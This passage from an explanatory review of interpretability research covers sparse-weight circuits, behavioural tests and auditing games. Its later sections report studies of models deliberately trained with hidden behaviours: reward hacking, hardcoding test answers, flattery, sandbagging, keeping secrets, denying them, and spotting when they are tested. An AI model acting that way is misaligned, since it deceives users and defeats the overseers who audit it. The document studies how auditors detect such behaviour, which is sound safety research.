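*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. But the pruned circuits did not always work the way the original model did.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would complete "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". The original model would not be expected to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a circuit for something the model never learned, although in this case the circuit needed more nodes.

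Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the gender of the first person named. The two people in the examples used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The original model gave the right answer 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original examples. Many of those 77 circuits used the shortcut and gave the wrong pronoun when the genders matched.

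Drori set the removed activations to zero rather than to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. He concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude the same about sparse training. The set of six subcomponents for "The princess lost" had a similar weakness, although it came from a dense model.

### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by asking when each weight matters across ordinary text. They sampled non-zero weights from the blocks of neurons in four models. They set each weight to zero in turn and used the KL divergence to find where in a text the model's predictions changed most. They gave a language model these places, with eight tokens of context on each side, and asked it for a short Python function that returns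 whether the weight matters at a given position. They repeated this 100 times and kept the best function.

A good rule has to pick out the places where the weight matters and leave out the places where it doesn't. Let L₀ be the original model's loss and L_zero its loss when the weight is zero everywhere. L_rule is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule holds, and L_not is the loss when it is active only where the rule doesn't hold. Then

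recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/(L_zero − L₀)
inverse = 1 − (L_not − L₀)/(L_zero − L₀)
score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

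A rule that always holds would score a perfect 1 without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rejected rules that held at more than half of all positions. A rule that picks half of the positions at random scores about 0.5 and fails.

A language model might also write a rule that fits only the text it has seen, so the researchers tested each rule on new text. The strictest measure used ten further pieces of text and required the average score both to pass and to be higher than chance variation would explain.

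| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which had the same training text and type of architecture. There, non-zero weights passed the strictest test about six times as often in the sparse model. The gap between the first and last rows is much larger, but Python may be easier to describe with short rules than general text. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of its results.)

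The pass rate depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules, varying by up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict version of the test. The ranking of the four models stayed the same.

### What a passing weight explains

One weight in the Python model matters where the current token is "import" or "from". This rule accounts for essentially all of the weight's effect on the loss, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes.

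Such rules can still reveal details that a description of a neuron leaves out. A neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered", also has weights that reduce its activity for "thought" and "believed".

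A weight that fails may also have a clear role that the rules cannot express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rules could also use the eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Most of the rules check only one token or its neighbours and cannot easily describe something like "this phrase refers to a person".

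The pass rates therefore probably underestimate how many weights have a describable role. But the test is lenient in one respect, since a weight can pass without anyone understanding its function. In the sparse models, the pass rate was higher among the weights that matter most, but it was still only about a quarter for weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the weights that are zero. About 99% of the Python model's weights are zero, so the total would be about 99% even if every other weight failed the test. Zeros do make a network easier to read, because they rule out connections, but only the remaining weights contribute to its output. Sparse training makes individual weights much more readable than ordinary training does, but most of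 the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description.

Setting weights to zero may not be enough on its own to make a network readable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing weights from a vision transformer made its weights more modular without making its computation more modular.

### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model took a week to train, a comparable sparse one would take about 2 to 19 years on the same hardware. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered non-zero weights don't fit into such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits.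 Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Drori's training code runs about three times as fast, but his models have at most 1.3 million non-zero weights, so he has not tested whether the method works at a larger scale.

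### Bridges to an existing model

Training a leading model this way is impractical, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connected the two with bridges. One bridge translates the dense model's activations at a given point into the sparse model's, and another translates them back.

Training rewards accurate translations. It also uses hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. With four layers, each containing attention and a block of neurons, there are 256 (2⁸) ways to choose which model performs each step, but the researchers trained only on hybrids that cross once.

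They then tested whether a change to a readable part of the sparse model would have the same effect in the dense one. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and took the sparse channel that represents the type of mark. If its activation is a for this string and a′ for one with a single mark, the change to the dense model's activations is

s · (a′ − a) · r

where r is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and s sets the strength of the change, from 0 to 1. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that recognises lines starting with words such as "while" made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

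The bridges therefore yielded directions that control two simple behaviours in a dense model. This does not show that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one, since a sparse model could reach matching activations by different steps. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting points, but this similarity in outputs does not show that they compute those outputs in the same way.

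Training a bridged sparse model that covered everything a leading model does would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow set of tasks instead, such as tasks where a model might deceive people or refuse requests. That would take less compute, but researchers would have to choose the behaviour in advance, and the sparse model might not explain what the dense model does outside those tasks.

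## What can be learned from behaviour alone?

Parameter decomposition and sparse training are attempts to make weights readable. Behavioural interpretability instead explains or predicts a network's behaviour from its inputs and outputs, without using the weights. Barez and colleagues define it as the study of pairs (x, f_θ(x)), where x comes from a finite set of test inputs.

The opacity of weights is an argument for studying behaviour alone. Users only encounter the function a network computes, and symmetries such as swapping neurons change the weights without changing that function. A researcher who studies only inputs and outputs therefore can't mistake an accidental feature of one set of weights for a fact about the network's behaviour.

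However, symmetries don't rule out studying a network's internals, because they also leave some internal quantities unchanged, such as the product aw in the absolute-value network. Researchers who study behaviour also see the function's outputs for only a small sample of inputs.

The function a network computes also doesn't determine how the network will respond to further training. Suppose a neuron computes a·ReLU(wx). The settings w = 1, a = 1 and w = 10, a = 0.1 both give x for every positive input. A small training step on a positive input x changes the output for that input in proportion to (a² + w²)x², which is 2x² for the first setting and about 100x² for the second. The same step therefore changes the second network's output about 50 times as much, although no test of inputs and outputs could have distinguished the two beforehand.

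### Changing one thing in the input

The most direct behavioural method is to change part of an input and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used it in *Would this change your answer?* to explain a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. A user had asked the model to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first parameter, rounds down and adds its second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9.

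The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers' system renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The model relied on what the names suggest instead of working through the arithmetic. This explanation predicts how other names will affect the model's answers, but it doesn't identify the weights or internal steps responsible.

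An AI agent ran this investigation. The system samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour, and then tests 5 to 15 prompt edits to find the cause. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

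Edits to a prompt can mislead if they change several things at once. Some behaviour is also unstable. For example, any small change in wording may change the name of a generated story's hero from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such unstable cases when they built their main test, so their results apply to behaviour with a fairly clear cause in the prompt.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

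Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on Shapley values from game theory. Calculating these values involves starting from a baseline input, switching its parts to their actual values one at a time, and recording how much the output changes at each step. A part's score is the average change in the output when that part is switched, taken over all possible orders.

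Take the function f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂| at the input (3, 1), where the output is 2. The scores for two different baselines are:

| Baseline | Changes if x₁ switches first | Changes if x₂ switches first | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁: +3, then x₂: −1 | x₂: +1, then x₁: +1 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | x₁: 0, then x₂: +2 | x₂: +2, then x₁: 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both calculations are correct, but the first gives all the credit to x₁ and the second gives it all to x₂, because each measures the change in output from a different baseline. An input that scores zero can still affect the output. With the baseline (0, 0), x₂ scores zero because its positive and negative effects cancel, yet changing x₂ from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 2 to 3.

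Calculating the scores exactly requires the output for every combination of switched and unswitched parts. A 30-word prompt has about a billion combinations, so in practice programs estimate the scores. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods give almost the same explanation when the model's weights change, and others give a different explanation when the input changes in a way that has no effect on the model. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for debugging and for deciding what to investigate further, but not as an account of how a model uses the highlighted inputs.

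### Measuring tendencies

Researchers can also give a model many prompts and measure how often it behaves in a certain way. Early tests checked whether language models had learned grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. Newer ones measure political leanings, flattery of users or willingness to help with harmful tasks. Researchers also usually test for emergent misalignment this way, by asking a model the same few questions many times.

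If 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce a behaviour, its rate is about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points. But this estimate also depends on the judge that labels the answers, often another language model. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the other answers. The measured rate will then be about 2.5%, and most of the flagged answers will be false alarms. Rare tendencies are therefore hard to measure even with many prompts.

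### What a perfect test record shows

The earlier limit of 0.03% for 10,000 tests without a failure comes from a short calculation. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the probability that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

The same calculation gives the limits for longer records:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
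|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be much lower, but the tests cannot show that. To rule out more than about one failure in a billion uses, testers would need to run more than a billion tests.

The limits that tests place on a model's failure rate can be badly wrong if actual use differs from the tests. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the prompts that testers draw from but 1 in 100 in actual use. A set of 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of including no such prompt. The testers would then report a failure rate below 0.03%, while a billion uses would produce 10 million failures.

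Testers can often find failures sooner by searching for them deliberately, for instance by trying known jailbreaks, than by testing at random. But the prompts they try are not a random sample of ordinary use, so a search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The same training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well in tests on held-out data but behave differently in use. In 2020, D'Amour and others called this problem underspecification. They found it in image recognition, language processing and medical applications, even among networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

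For example, tests with only positive inputs cannot distinguish ReLU(x) from |x|, because both return x. In a later case, some of Wang and Murfet's parentheses models counted the parentheses while others checked the nesting. Barez and colleagues cite further studies, up to 2026, in which models reach equal scores, some by a robust method and others by a brittle shortcut.

If two networks differ in behaviour, some input will reveal the difference, so underspecification doesn't show that behavioural evidence is inadequate in principle. For the parentheses models, a string such as "))((" is enough. But someone has to think of trying that input, and the models' scores on the original tests give no reason to. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so even a well-chosen test may not show what they do in ordinary use.

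### Auditing games

Auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and others try to find it, can measure how much access to a network's internals helps. In a 2025 game by Marks and others, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. This shows that such audits can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. People also cannot play the same game again once they know the answer.

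Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, opposing AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

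The agent could always chat with the model, and it usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent ran 16 times for each model and tool.

Some of the outside tools change the role the model writes in. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, it continues plain text that isn't part of a conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the results.

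| Tool in addition to chat | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outside | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Outside | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Outside | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Outside | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Outside | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was the worst of the five inside tools. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the inside tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

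The best outside tools clearly performed best in this comparison, but much of their advantage came from the helper model, without which they did no better than chat alone. Text completion also worked unusually well on models that had learned from documents, which are themselves plain text, succeeding in over 80% of those audits. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

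Inside tools helped with some behaviours. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the scaffolded outside tools did slightly better, with 15 each. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, no inside tool helped. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded user sampling, because the model tended to invent users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

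A low score can also reflect how an agent uses a tool. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers in the test. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also ignored plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable agent might therefore benefit more from both kinds of tool.

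### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or, in another version, a woman. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret.

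When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling let the auditor uncover the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Information from the activations helped too, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. No method worked well for the secret word on direct prompts.

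An earlier version of the experiment overstated how well methods that look inside the model work. Two of the models were trained almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces in their activations. When Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, the secrets became harder to read from inside the models. Most auditing games plant a behaviour with a short burst of training, so they may overstate how well such methods would find a behaviour that developed in another way.

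However, some evidence suggests that a model's activations can reveal more than its behaviour alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to identify models that were hiding their abilities. Classifiers trained on activations did better than methods that used only the models' behaviour, but they raised false alarms, and the auditors still misjudged most of the models.

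### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues used behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, such as renaming max and min, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They had already run every edit, and counted the correct answer as yes if the behaviour's rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had moved by at most 15.

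Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of these tools improved the agents' predictions for either model studied. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and when the researchers tried to improve the prompts and settings.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The cause of a natural mistake is normally in the prompt, where an agent without tools can see it too. In auditing games, by contrast, a planted secret often stands out in the activations because it is unrelated to the conversation.

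This is good evidence against using these tools for this task, but the test favours behavioural explanations because it includes only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain. Anyone who can run the model could try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues say that tools that look inside the model matter most where no such check exists, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. They also suggest that activations may not be enough to show causes, and that tools may need to use the weights or circuits.

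Researchers tested whether models have access to their own internals by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. If a model could use information about itself that outsiders lack, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. But Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa.

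### When is internal evidence necessary?

Barez and colleagues argue that researchers need internal evidence to find intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, to understand how the model produces a behaviour, to show that it lacks an ability, or to guarantee something about its behaviour on inputs outside the tested range. For most other purposes, they consider behavioural methods faster and cheaper, and often good enough.

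Their list covers what outside evidence cannot provide, but current inside tools may not be able to provide it either. The proofs that Hadad and colleagues obtained from the weights of small image networks cover untested inputs, but only in a tiny region around each image. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for large language models. In the auditing experiments, outside methods also found many behaviours that models had learned to conceal, so finding hidden behaviour doesn't always require inside access.

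Behavioural and internal evidence can correct each other. If a probe suggests that a model is being deceptive, Barez and colleagues recommend intervening on the activations to check whether this is a false alarm. If a behavioural test finds a jailbreak, studying the internals may show why the safeguard failed. Internal evidence can also suggest which inputs to test. Gao and colleagues studied a bracket-counting circuit and correctly predicted that the model would fail on long lists.

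Behavioural tests are equally important as a check on methods that examine a model's internals, because these methods can fail without warning. A steering vector that works on one set of prompts may have no effect on another, and researchers can discover this only by checking the model's outputs. Researchers who find no circuit for deception may have examined only 30% of the computation. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how much of a model they examined and to combine their findings with behavioural tests and, where possible, formal proofs.

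Internal evidence may not always be necessary. If better training made hidden behaviour rare, and developers could establish that a model was safe without examining its internals, there would be less need to understand its mechanisms. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, but Barez and colleagues expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.
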